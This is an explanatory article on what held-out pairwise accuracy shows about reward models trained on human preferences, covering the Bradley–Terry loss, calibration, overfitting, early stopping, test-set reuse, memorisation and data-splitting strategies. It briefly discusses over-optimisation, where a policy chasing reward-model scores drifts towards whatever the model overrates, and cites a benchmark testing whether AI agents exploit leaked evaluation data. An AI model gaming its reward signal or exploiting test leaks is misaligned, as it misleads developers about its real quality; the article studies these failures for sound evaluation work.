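# What held-out accuracy shows about whether a model has learned human preferences

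## Preference models, pairwise accuracy and what "learned preferences" can mean

A preference model, or reward model, is a machine-learning system that gives numerical scores to options such as chatbot answers, article summaries or clips of a robot moving. Developers train the model on people's choices between pairs of options, so that the options people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. The scores stand in for human judgment where asking a person every time would be too slow or too expensive. Their best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers adjust a policy (the chatbot or robot controller) so that its outputs get higher scores.

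Developers usually test a preference model by setting aside some of the labelled pairs before training, then counting how often the trained model scores the chosen option above the rejected one. Guessing gives 50%. A model that reaches 75% on enough pairs has learned something from the data, and people often say it has "learned human preferences". That phrase can mean several things, and held-out accuracy is much better evidence for some of them than for others.

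### From choices to scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for most later work. The researchers wanted to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without a hand-written reward function. Contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, marked the two as equally good, or said they could not compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The researchers counted a clear choice as one vote for the preferred clip and a tie as half a vote for each, and discarded the incomparable pairs.

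Chatbot developers do much the same with text. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two responses at each turn. The workers chose the more helpful response or, in separate conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. They also marked how strong their preference was. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated all the rest as equal. The model therefore receives a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, with no record of how much better the chosen one was, or why.

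The model has to turn each option into one number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual design for text. Developers add a small layer to an existing language model, and this layer converts the model's internal representation of the prompt and response, usually at the last token, into a single score r.

A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects these scores to choices. In its original form each item has a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge picks A over B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score, p = e^r, gives the form that preference models use:

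P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. One point of preference-model score corresponds to about 174 chess rating points.

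Each probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. A score of 4.2 by itself therefore has no meaning as a probability, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading a single score as confidence that a response is correct.

Training then works as follows. For each pair, the formula gives the probability that the model assigns to the choice the person actually made. The loss for that pair is the negative logarithm of this probability:

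loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is close to zero when the model gave the human choice a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. An optimiser adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over the training pairs. The push a pair exerts on its score gap is proportional to one minus the probability of the human choice, so pairs contribute most when the model gets them badly wrong and little when it already orders them correctly by a wide margin. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

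*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions from which the formula follows. Every response has a fixed true utility. Each annotator judges that utility with a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve. (A Gaussian curve would give a slightly different model, which goes back to Thurstone in 1927.) Under these assumptions, the score describes a population of annotators rather than any individual. A probability of 0.525 could mean that everyone finds the two responses nearly equal, or that 52.5% of people strongly prefer one and 47.5% strongly prefer the other, and a single score per response can't distinguish these cases.

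The formula also cannot represent circular preferences. If most people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, any three scores will get at least one of those majorities wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that real data often violate the formula's assumptions, which include that preferences are transitive, that one number captures everything relevant, and that annotators have no individual effects. The formula can still be useful, but a "learned preference" is, from the start, a one-dimensional summary of many people's choices.

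Scoring text also differs from ranking chess players because most responses appear in too few comparisons to be rated on their own record. Sun and colleagues compare preference modelling with a public chatbot leaderboard, where people had made more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, so each chatbot had taken part in over 26,000 on average and could be rated on its own results. In a preference dataset, a given response typically appears in only one comparison, so its score has to come from features it shares with other responses, such as wording, length, content or tone. The same is true of any response the model has never seen. The training loss does not show which features determine the scores, so this remains an open question for every preference model.

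### Pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs

Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the model scores the chosen option above the rejected one. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also counts each pair with equal scores as half a correct pair.

In a typical report of pairwise accuracy, *DualEval* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating language models, compares two reward models with human verdicts. The paper's own reward model picked the human winner in 73.9% of 195 coding pairs and 87.5% of 120 mathematics pairs, while a public model did so in 57.3% and 70.8%. The test reasonably included only pairs in which a person had named a clear winner, but keeping the near-ties would probably have made it harder. Accuracy depends on the set of pairs as well as the model, as the gap between the same model's coding and mathematics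 figures shows.

Developers normally divide their labelled pairs into three sets. The optimiser fits the model's weights to the training set. Developers don't fit the weights to the validation set, but they use it to choose which version of the model to keep, how large to make it and how strongly to constrain its weights. Christiano and colleagues, for example, adjusted the constraint on each network until its loss on the validation pairs was between 1.1 and 1.5 times its loss on the training pairs. Developers should use the test set only to report results, not to make any decision about the model, so that its pairs are as new to the finished model as future pairs would be.

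Test set sizes vary with their purpose. For their main dataset of about 140,000 comparisons, the Anthropic researchers used 95% for training and 5%, or about 7,000 pairs, for testing. To examine the model's probabilities in detail, they used a 65/35 split, because grouping test pairs by score gap requires many more pairs.

### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy depends only on the sign of the score gap. Suppose the chosen response scores 0.1 higher than the rejected one in one pair and 3 higher in another. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that the chosen response is preferred is 0.525 in the first pair and 0.953 in the second, but each pair counts as one correct answer. Wrong answers also count the same whether the gap is 0.1 or 3.

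Two other measures keep the information that accuracy discards. Log loss, the training loss computed on held-out pairs, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the human choice. Lower is better, and a model that always assigns 0.5 scores 0.693. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard example of weather forecasts, in which it rains on 30% of the days that a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, if a preference model is calibrated, people choose the higher-scoring option in 70% of the pairs where the model gives that option a probability of 0.7. Expected calibration error is a common summary of calibration. To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins, measure the gap between the average prediction and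 the observed frequency in each bin, and average those gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions it contains.

A made-up example shows how much the measures can differ. Three models order the same 75 of 100 test pairs correctly and the other 25 wrongly. Each model keeps the same gap between its scores for the two options in every pair, and the models differ only in the size of that gap.

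| Score gap in every pair | Probability given to the higher-scoring option | Pairwise accuracy | Log loss | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 75% | 0.669 | under-confident by 0.225 |
| 1.1 | 0.750 | 75% | 0.562 | calibrated |
| 3 | 0.953 | 75% | 0.799 | over-confident by 0.203 |

Multiplying every score of the first model by 30 produces the third model. The accuracy stays the same, but the log loss becomes worse than that of assigning 50% to each option, because the third model assigns very high probability to the wrong option in the 25 pairs it gets wrong. Good calibration alone doesn't make a model good either. A model that gives every option the same score is useless for choosing between them, but it is perfectly calibrated if the pairs come in random order.

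Thies and colleagues examined models from the public benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025) and found a strong but imperfect correlation between calibration and accuracy. The Anthropic researchers plotted their models' accuracy against the score gap and compared it with the curve the formula predicts. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve closely, and models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together were slightly under-confident. The researchers took this as a reason to trust the scores as a training signal, at least on data like the training data and within the range of scores they had checked.

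Whether the lost information matters depends on what the scores are for. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, since any transformation of the scores that preserves the order still identifies the best response. That holds for a developer who generates ten answers and keeps the top-scoring one. But reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between scores, which helps determine how strongly each update changes the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are.

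### Three claims in one phrase

Suppose a model picks the human choice in 75% of test pairs. Someone who says it has learned people's preferences may mean only that it will do about as well on further labels from the same source, with similar prompts, responses from the same systems, and the same pool of annotators working under the same instructions. This prediction claim is modest, and it is the one a held-out test checks most directly.

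The reasons claim goes further and holds that the model predicts people's choices from the features people care about. Suppose a cooking assistant's users choose recipes that work, and in the collected data those recipes also happen to be longer. A model that scores only length could predict new labels from that source very well, so the prediction claim would be true of it but the reasons claim would be false. Length here is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with people's choices but isn't the reason for them.

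Judging the reasons claim requires some idea of what people care about from a source other than the labels. If some users like recipes to be long, length is one of their reasons, but the labels alone may not show which users those are. The Anthropic researchers made this distinction. After showing that their models "are learning something and are well-calibrated", they used a separate set of comparisons to test whether the models favoured helpful and harmless behaviour "according to some independent standard".

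The guidance claim is that the model's scores can safely guide a policy. Developers usually need this to be true, but it concerns options that do not exist yet. A policy trained on the cooking model's scores would produce longer and longer recipes, well beyond the lengths in the test set, where there would be no reason to expect the relation between length and quality to hold. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) makes the general point that high accuracy on data like the training data does not necessarily imply robust alignment once the model is in use.

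How much the claims differ in practice depends on how heavily a developer relies on the scores. If the developer uses the model only to choose between two new responses, produced in the same way as the test pairs, its choices will match people's about as often as they did in the test, and the prediction claim is nearly all the developer needs. A developer who trains against the same scores for thousands of steps needs much more than the prediction claim.

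### The inference, premise by premise

Inferring the stronger claims from held-out accuracy requires extra assumptions. Measurement theorists make such assumptions explicit through what *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls the argument-based account, which treats validity as a property of a score's interpretation, not of the test that produced it. Whoever uses the score first states the conclusion they want to draw, then the premises that, together with the measurement, would imply it. A preference model's held-out accuracy requires six such premises. The prediction claim rests on premises 1 and 2, the reasons claim adds 3 and 4, and the guidance claim adds 5 and 6.

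1. **The score is free of fitting and selection.** Nobody trained the model on the test pairs, and nobody used them to choose between versions of it. An accuracy on the validation set fails this condition if developers used that set for early stopping, that is, to decide when to end training.

2. **The test pairs are independent and numerous enough.** They are new cases and not near-copies of training pairs, and there are enough of them that luck cannot account for the result.

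3. **The labels record preferences.** *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes labels as judgments that people make under instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure. The premise is that such a judgment reflects what the person would want from the system. The word "preference" is itself unsettled here: Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, argue that RLHF draws on costs, rewards and preferences, which are different kinds of thing. Where annotators disagree, their disagreement also sets an accuracy ceiling, which changes what a figure such as 75% means.

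4. **The accuracy comes from the right features.** The model orders the pairs correctly because of what people care about in them, and not because of a shortcut that happens to point the same way in this dataset.

5. **The accuracy holds on other data.** It carries over to prompts, responses and people that the dataset did not cover.

6. **The accuracy survives use.** Once a policy is chasing high scores, its outputs change because of the scores, and they drift towards whatever the model overrates. The premise is that higher scores go on meaning better outputs under that pressure. Over-optimisation is the name for what happens when they stop.

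## Overfitting, early stopping and memorisation

A preference model is usually more accurate on the pairs it was trained on than on pairs held out of training, and the difference is called the generalisation gap. A model that scores 78% on training pairs and 75% on held-out pairs has a gap of 3 points. A model that scores 99% and 65% has a gap of 34 points and has overfitted, meaning that much of its training accuracy comes from peculiarities of the training pairs.

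A large gap between training and held-out accuracy usually means that the developers had too little data for a model of that size, or that they regularised it too weakly, doing too little to stop it from fitting every detail of the training data. If the gap is small, neither is the main problem. As developers add data of the same kind, training accuracy tends to fall and held-out accuracy tends to rise until they meet, so the first model's held-out accuracy could hardly exceed 78% however many pairs its developers added.

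A small gap between training and held-out accuracy does not show that a model has learned human preferences. A model that gives every option the same score gets 50% on both sets, so it has no gap. Problems that affect both sets equally also don't widen the gap. If the annotators hurried, they did so on both sets. If a shortcut such as length correlates with people's choices in both sets, a model that relies on it will have a small gap. Nor is a small gap evidence against over-optimisation, which arises later, when a policy trains on the scores.

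### Why loss can rise while accuracy stays flat

Developers often track both log loss and accuracy on the validation set during training. The loss may start to rise after one pass through the training data while the accuracy hardly changes.

The loss can rise while accuracy stays the same because widening a score gap adds more loss when the model orders the pair wrongly than it removes when the order is correct. When a model orders a pair wrongly by a gap of g, the loss on that pair is log(1 + e^g), which is roughly g once g is large. When it orders a pair correctly by the same gap, the loss is log(1 + e^(−g)), which is already close to zero. The over-confident model from the earlier example orders 75% of pairs correctly, with a gap of 3 in every pair. Doubling every gap to 6 lowers the loss by about 0.05 on each correct pair and raises it by about 2.95 on each wrong one. The average loss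 rises from 0.80 to 1.50, and the accuracy is still 75%.

Once a model orders nearly all its training pairs correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by widening the gap between the two scores in each pair. The loss keeps falling however wide the gaps get.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how severe overfitting can be with only three options. Option 1 has a true score of 1, and options 2 and 3 each have a true score of 0. Annotators compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times but options 1 and 3 only once. By the Bradley–Terry formula, option 1 wins that single comparison with probability 0.73. Whichever option wins, the training loss is lowest when the score gap between options 1 and 3 is infinite, because the data contain only one outcome for that pair. The model is then certain which option will win a new comparison, although option 1 wins only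 73% of the time, so its expected loss on that pair is infinite. If option 3 won the training comparison, the model also ranks the two options in the wrong order. Yet this pair accounts for about one comparison in a thousand, so overall accuracy barely changes in either case.

Most preference data are closer to the example's single comparison than to its thousand, because a given response typically appears in only one pair. The example assumes that each score can be set separately. A neural network can't do this, but training still pushes it to widen the gaps between scores.

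Zhu and colleagues also trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They replaced the human labels with labels from a larger reward model, which they treated as the truth. With ordinary training, the models began to overfit after one or two epochs (full passes through the training data). Test accuracy dropped much less on a second dataset, which contained text summaries. The training methods differed little in loss and accuracy there, but policies trained on the resulting scores still differed clearly in quality, as measured by the larger model.

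A rising validation loss doesn't always mean a worse model, though. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Before any preference modelling, OpenAI's researchers trained a language model to imitate written demonstrations. Its validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but with further training, up to 16 epochs, its outputs got higher scores from a reward model and higher ratings from people. Although this model generated text rather than predicting preferences, the right measure for a preference model also depends on what its developers want it for.

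### How developers limit overfitting

Christiano and colleagues trained several networks and averaged their scores. They trained each network on a random sample of the comparisons, as large as the full set and drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared more than once and others not at all. For each network, they held out 1/e of the data, or about 37%, as a validation set. They probably chose this fraction because a sample drawn this way misses about 1/e of the comparisons on average.

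The researchers then used the validation sets to guide the regularisation, a penalty on large weights. They aimed for a validation loss 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss, not the smallest possible gap between the two. A ratio very close to 1 can mean that the penalty is too strong for the network to learn the finer patterns in people's choices, while a ratio far above 1.5 suggests that the network is fitting noise.

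They also assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, because annotators make some mistakes even when one clip is far better. Under this assumption, the predicted probability of either choice never drops below 5%. The loss on a single pair therefore can't exceed about 3, however far apart the clips' predicted rewards are, which prevents the very large penalties described above.

The InstructGPT researchers met a different cause of overfitting. Their labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single epoch. A response in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, so the model could update on it eight times in what counted as one pass. The researchers instead processed all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged their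 losses, and both validation accuracy and log loss improved considerably. Lambert adds that averaging also prevents prompts with more responses from dominating the training. (Overlap between pairs matters in a test set too, where it makes the score less precise than the number of pairs suggests.)

Many developers train for only one epoch. For example, *SuperHF* (2023), which presents a method for training language models on reward scores, split its preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half for a single epoch, and tested each model on the other half. The average accuracy was 67%.

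Zhu and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why such short training works. They consider a model that keeps a separate score for each option and starts with all the scores equal. After one gradient step, meaning one adjustment of the scores to reduce the loss over the whole dataset, the gap between options a and b is

r(a) − r(b) = α × [(wins of a − losses of a) − (wins of b − losses of b)]

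where α is the size of the step. In the example with three options, option 1 wins about 731 of its thousand comparisons with option 2 and loses about 269. Its net total is therefore about +462, give or take the one comparison with option 3. Option 2 has about −462, and option 3 has +1 or −1. Option 1 comes out on top whoever won the single comparison. An option with few comparisons can't move far from its starting score, so one lucky result does little damage.

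The same formula shows a drawback of stopping after one step. Options 2 and 3 are equally good, but their scores are then about 460 units apart, only because annotators compared one of them far more often. Real training also differs from this example, since an epoch contains hundreds or thousands of steps and a network's scores all depend on shared weights. The theorem makes the benefit of short training plausible but doesn't show that one epoch is the right amount.

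Zhu and colleagues propose softening the labels so that the model can be trained for longer. A label starts at 1 for the winner, and after each epoch it moves part of the way towards the probability that the model currently predicts. If the data contain many comparisons of a pair, the prediction quickly approaches the observed frequency, before the label has changed much. If there are few, the prediction stays near 0.5 and the label drifts towards 0.5 as well, so training pushes the two scores apart less and less. In the experiments on Anthropic's data, the test loss kept falling with this method after ordinary training had begun to overfit. But this method also needs a stopping point. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, it can settle only where all the scores are equal.

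### One epoch or five

Reports differ on how much harm a second epoch does. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, says that reward models memorise heavily, "causing catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch over the same data". Cohere therefore trained its reward model in two stages on different data. The first stage was one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality pairs, which an ensemble of reward models had relabelled. The second used about 350,000 high-quality pairs, with smaller batches and a much lower learning rate.

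They also used soft labels. Even for their most reliable pairs, the target probability was 0.999, not 1, so the best score gap was about 6.9 instead of infinite. For reliable ties the target was 0.5, so the best gap was zero.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, report that training reward models for longer than usual did not significantly lower their accuracy on the evaluation set. The reward models were based on a 7-billion-parameter language model and trained on three datasets, ranging from about 18,000 to 100,000 pairs. Training normally stopped when evaluation accuracy stopped rising, which took one or two epochs, but for one analysis it continued for five.

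The two groups may have measured different things. Singhal and colleagues refer to accuracy, while Cohere's report gives no figure for the collapse and doesn't name the measure. If Cohere's developers were looking at log loss, both observations could be true of the same model.

The models may also have differed in how much they memorised. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual training pairs over the five epochs and found that the score gaps for most of them stayed near zero. A model that hasn't fitted most of its training pairs has little scope to overfit.

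*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) makes that second explanation less convincing on its own. The researchers trained reward models for three epochs on two datasets. Validation loss and accuracy were best after the first epoch, which agrees with the advice from 2022. By the third epoch the models had memorised most of their training pairs, yet accuracy had fallen only from 65% to 63% on one dataset and from 72% to 69% on the other. So heavy memorisation can go with a small loss of accuracy, at least in small models (these had 1 billion parameters, and the number trained was only about 2% of that). Runs longer than three epochs had substantially worse validation scores. The difference in measures seems the more likely explanation for most of the contrast, although model size, learning rate and data could contribute.

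### Early stopping as selection

Early stopping limits overfitting to the training pairs, but it introduces a smaller problem. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in training, and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy. Because these accuracies are noisy, the chosen checkpoint is likely to be good, but chance is also likely to have raised its score on those particular validation pairs.

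Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints that are all truly 70% accurate, and scores each on 1,000 validation pairs. The standard error of each score, which is its typical distance from the true accuracy, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.45 percentage points. The largest of 20 independent, normally distributed errors is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the highest-scoring checkpoint will score about 72.7% on average, 2.7 points above its true accuracy by chance alone.

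In practice the errors are correlated, because checkpoints from one training run order most pairs the same way. Chance tends to raise or lower their scores together, so picking the best checkpoint inflates the score less than it would if the errors were independent. The table shows how the expected best score for the same 20 checkpoints depends on how often any two of them disagree.

| Pairs that two checkpoints order differently | Correlation between their errors | Expected best score |
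|---|---|---|
| 42% | 0 | 72.7% |
| 10% | 0.76 | 71.3% |
| 4% | 0.90 | 70.8% |

The luck also depends on the size of the validation set. With 10,000 pairs instead of 1,000, the luck in the top row shrinks from 2.7 points to about 0.9. The number of candidates has a smaller effect, since going from 20 independent candidates to 1,000 raises the luck from 2.7 points to about 4.7. But developers also compare learning rates, model sizes, penalties and ways of filtering the data, and models trained in different ways disagree on more pairs than neighbouring checkpoints do.

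When the candidates differ in quality, selection finds better ones, so it is a sensible way to pick a model. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), for instance, trained a preference-based reward model for 30 epochs and kept the version with the best pairwise accuracy. However, that accuracy is a biased estimate of how the chosen model will do on new pairs.

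Singhal and colleagues appear to have reported accuracy on the same sets they used to decide when to stop training. The smallest set had about 1,600 pairs, and their standard model scored 61.5% on it, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. They chose among few checkpoints, so luck probably added at most a point, which is far too little to explain why the model beat guessing. But another of their training methods scored 62.5% on the same pairs, and a point would be enough to make that comparison uncertain.

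The remedy is to choose the checkpoint using one set and report its performance on another. Zhu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on a large validation set, then measured its loss on a test set they had not used for training or for choosing checkpoints.

### Using one test set many times

A test set stays clean only if its results don't influence the model. If a team changes the training data because it dislikes a test result, then tests again on the same pairs, it is using the test set for validation, even if no test pair enters the training data.

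Reusing a test set can inflate accuracy more than picking the best of several candidates does, because the results of many tests can be combined. Suppose 101 models order pairs by tossing a coin, and someone scores them all on the same 1,000 test pairs. The best will get about 54% by luck. But this person could also reverse the choices of every model that scored below 50%, then let all 101 vote on each pair. The vote combines each model's tiny advantage on these particular pairs, so the combined model scores about 60% on the test set, though it would get 50% on new pairs.

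No developer would do this on purpose, but a team does a mild version of it when it keeps changes that raise the test score and drops those that lower it. Public benchmarks are especially vulnerable because any developer can test against them as often as they like.

Dwork and colleagues addressed overfitting to a reused held-out set in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). In their method, an analyst submits questions without seeing the held-out data directly. The method returns the result from the training data unless the held-out result differs from it by more than a set threshold, in which case it returns the held-out result with some random noise added. Each answer reveals little about the held-out data, so the analyst can use the same set for many more questions. For a single preference model, it is simpler and usually good enough to set some pairs aside at the start and use them once.

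### What reward models memorise

An untouched test set gives an honest estimate of accuracy on similar pairs. It doesn't reveal which training pairs the model remembers, or what it had to remember them for. Verhoeven and colleagues examined this in July 2026, using a measure called counterfactual memorisation. They define it for each pair as follows:

counterfactual memorisation = (average probability of the human choice when the pair is in the training data) − (average probability of the human choice when it is not)

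Suppose models that trained on a pair give the human choice an average probability of 0.95, and models that didn't train on it give 0.40. The pair's memorisation score is the difference, 0.55, because the models get the pair right only after seeing it. If the models that hadn't seen the pair gave 0.90, the score would be 0.05, because they could work out the answer from other pairs. A pair that models get wrong whether or not they trained on it can also score near zero, so the researchers analysed the two averages separately as well as their difference.

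The measure requires many models, so the researchers made 25 overlapping training subsets from each dataset and trained a model on each subset. Every pair was in 20 subsets and missing from the other five. They left out all of a person's pairs together so that a model couldn't learn someone's tastes from one conversation and apply them to a held-out one. They also arranged the subsets so that no two people were both missing from more than three of them.

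The two datasets record people's choices in their own conversations with chatbots. PRISM has 57,900 pairs and about 1,400 users from 38 countries. Its users rated responses from 1 to 100, and the responses at the start of each conversation came from a pool of 21 language models. The researchers took a balanced English-language part of Community Alignment, with 137,000 pairs and about 770 users in India and the United States. These users picked the best of four responses, all from the same language model.

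The researchers trained for three epochs, past the point of best validation accuracy, to study memorisation. The training loss dropped sharply each time a new epoch began, as happens when a model is trained again on pairs it has memorised.

To find out what the memorised pairs had in common, the researchers described each response with 84 automatically assigned features, such as length, emotion, politeness and whether it complied with the request. They added information about the users and the responding models, then used a small neural network to predict each pair's results from the differences between its two responses. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment. The researchers also estimated how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

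Memorisation was strongest where people had preferred one response by a wide margin. As the margin grew, models gave the human choice a higher probability on pairs they had trained on, but on unseen pairs the margin made little difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste of capacity, arguing that a good model would learn general rules for the obvious cases and save memorisation for close or controversial ones. The training method may partly explain the result in PRISM, because the researchers included users' margins in the loss. They didn't do so for Community Alignment, where the margin still predicted memorisation better than any other feature. However, they had to estimate that margin from prompts that several users had answered.

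In both datasets, memorisation was linked to how the data was collected. In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each response. The reward models had learned to favour the style of certain chatbots, and they memorised the cases where a user preferred a response from a less popular one. In Community Alignment, the response pairs from users with at most a secondary education stood out. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. The reward models never received this information directly and could only infer it from the users' prompts and choices.

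The models applied simple rules too widely. On unseen pairs, they favoured responses that were longer, more complex or more compliant. They memorised the exceptions, such as pairs where the user had preferred a refusal or a short answer. A second analysis, which used an algorithm to find recurring differences between responses instead of a prepared list, gave a similar result on PRISM. In the pairs that models got right only after training on them, the chosen response was often brief, sometimes a single word.

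How much of this counts as error is debatable. Verhoeven and colleagues treat the identity of the responding model as an artefact unrelated to why people prefer a response. But in PRISM the reward models ranked the 21 chatbots much as the users did, and the users presumably had reasons for their ranking. A style associated with a better chatbot may be partly a shortcut and partly a sign of real quality, and this study can't separate the two.

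The researchers also acknowledge that each pair was held out only five times, which makes the average for unseen pairs, and therefore the memorisation score, noisy. Because they held out whole users, differences between people could be mistaken for differences between pairs, although scores varied much more within each person's pairs than between people. The results are associations, and showing that a feature causes memorisation would require controlled changes inside the model. A smaller repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model gave closely matching results, but the researchers draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters.

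### How memorisation coexists with a good held-out score

Pairs with high memorisation scores were rare in both datasets. Models got most pairs right whether or not they had trained on them, and these pairs raise held-out accuracy.

The average memorisation score over all pairs is a generalisation gap, measured in probability instead of accuracy. It doesn't show how the memorisation is spread across pairs. If the gap is 0.08, every pair could have a score of 0.08, which would mean the model is slightly overconfident on all of them. Or 90% of pairs could have a score of zero and the other 10% a score of 0.8, which would mean the model has learned a rule that works for most pairs and has memorised the exceptions. If those exceptions are the refusals and the short answers, the second model will be wrong about most new cases of that kind, even though its held-out accuracy could be the same as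 the first model's.

Memorising exceptions lowers held-out accuracy somewhat, but learning features of the dataset as general rules can raise it. Verhoeven and colleagues kept training users and held-out users apart, but the same 21 chatbots answered both groups in PRISM, and both groups in Community Alignment included people from the second wave of recruitment. A reward model that favours a popular chatbot's style will therefore do well on held-out PRISM pairs even without overfitting or selection, and it may lose that advantage on responses from a chatbot that wasn't in its training data. The researchers therefore recommend holding out entire groups of users or entire response models for testing.

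## How the held-out pairs are chosen and how precise the score is

A test pair can be new to a preference model even if its prompt, its annotator and the chatbots that wrote its responses all appear in the training data. When developers split the data, they decide which of these the training and test sets can share, and that choice determines whether the score measures accuracy on new prompts, annotators or chatbots. The choice also affects the score's precision, because a thousand pairs from ten prompts contain much less information than a thousand pairs from a thousand prompts.

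### What each split keeps apart

The simplest method assigns each labelled pair to the training or test set at random. This works badly when annotators rank several responses to one prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, so holding out a random tenth leaves about 32 in training. If the training pairs include A beating B and B beating C, a model that has memorised those results can order A above C in the test set without having learned why anyone preferred A. Chat data have a similar problem. The prompt for a later turn usually includes the response the person chose earlier, so the training text can contain the answer to a test pair.

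Splitting by prompt or by whole conversation keeps related pairs in the same set. But people reuse instructions across prompts. A company might send the same instruction hundreds of times with a different article pasted below it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and kept at most 200 prompts per customer. It also put all of a customer's prompts in the same set, so the test prompts came from customers absent from the training data.

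Splitting by annotator tests whether a model can predict the choices of people it has no data on. Annotators have habits, such as a liking for bullet points, and a model can profit from them if the same people labelled both sets. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built an artificial version of this leak to see whether AI agents would exploit it. Each case in their data came from an entity, such as a user or a device, and had the target value

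target = signal from the features + fixed offset for the entity + noise

A predictor can apply the signal it learns to any entity, but it can learn an entity's offset only from earlier results for that entity. Offsets therefore help only when the test set includes entities the predictor has already seen. Preference models usually don't receive the annotator's name, but where annotators write their own prompts, their topics and phrasing can identify them.

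A split by response model holds out every pair that includes a response from certain chatbots. This would expose the problem in the PRISM data, where reward models had learned to favour the styles of popular chatbots, but it removes many pairs from training. Suppose 21 chatbots are paired with each other equally often and a developer holds out five of them. Then 57% of the pairs are between two familiar chatbots and can be used for training, 5% are between two unfamiliar ones, and 38% are mixed, with one of each. Mixed pairs are a weaker test because the model may choose based only on the familiar chatbot's style.

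Splitting by date can reveal changes that a random split hides. The InstructGPT researchers revised their labelling instructions during the project, so a random split would put labels made under every version into both sets. Xue, Liu and Hu (2026), in *ZOOWORK-SHOPRANKER*, trained models to choose which of two products better fits a shopper's search, using labels from AI judges rather than people. They took the training and test queries from different periods of a search engine's traffic, then confirmed that the two sets had no query in common. This check matters because popular queries recur. If accuracy falls from one period to another, the developer still has to find out whether the instructions, the customers or the responses changed.

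| Unit held out | What training and test data can still share | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | Prompts, responses, annotators, response models | Filling in missing comparisons between familiar responses |
| Prompt or conversation | Near-copies of prompts, prompt writers, annotators, response models | New prompts from the same sources, judged by the same people |
| Annotator | Prompts and responses, recruitment, instructions | Choices of other people from the same pool |
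| Response model | Prompts, annotators, styles of related chatbots | Responses from a chatbot that was not in the training data |
| Date | Returning annotators and customers, repeated prompts | Labels from another period |

Developers can combine these splits, but this leaves fewer labels for training and testing. If they hold out 20% of the prompts and 20% of the annotators, and annotators received prompts at random, only 4% of the labels have both a new prompt and a new annotator. Another 64% have neither and are available for training. The other 32% have one but not the other, so they fit in neither set. Even a combined split tests only the prediction claim, because a shortcut that works across prompts, people and months will raise the score on every split.

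### InstructGPT's test on new labellers

The InstructGPT researchers measured how much their reward models depended on who had labelled the training data. They split the labellers into five groups with about the same amount of data each. They trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating the groups so that each was the test group once. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

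The models matched the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4 ± 0.4% of the time and those of labellers in the held-out group 69.6 ± 0.9% of the time. An appendix to the paper swaps the two figures, but the main text calls the held-out result "a small decrease", which is correct only if 69.6% is the held-out figure.

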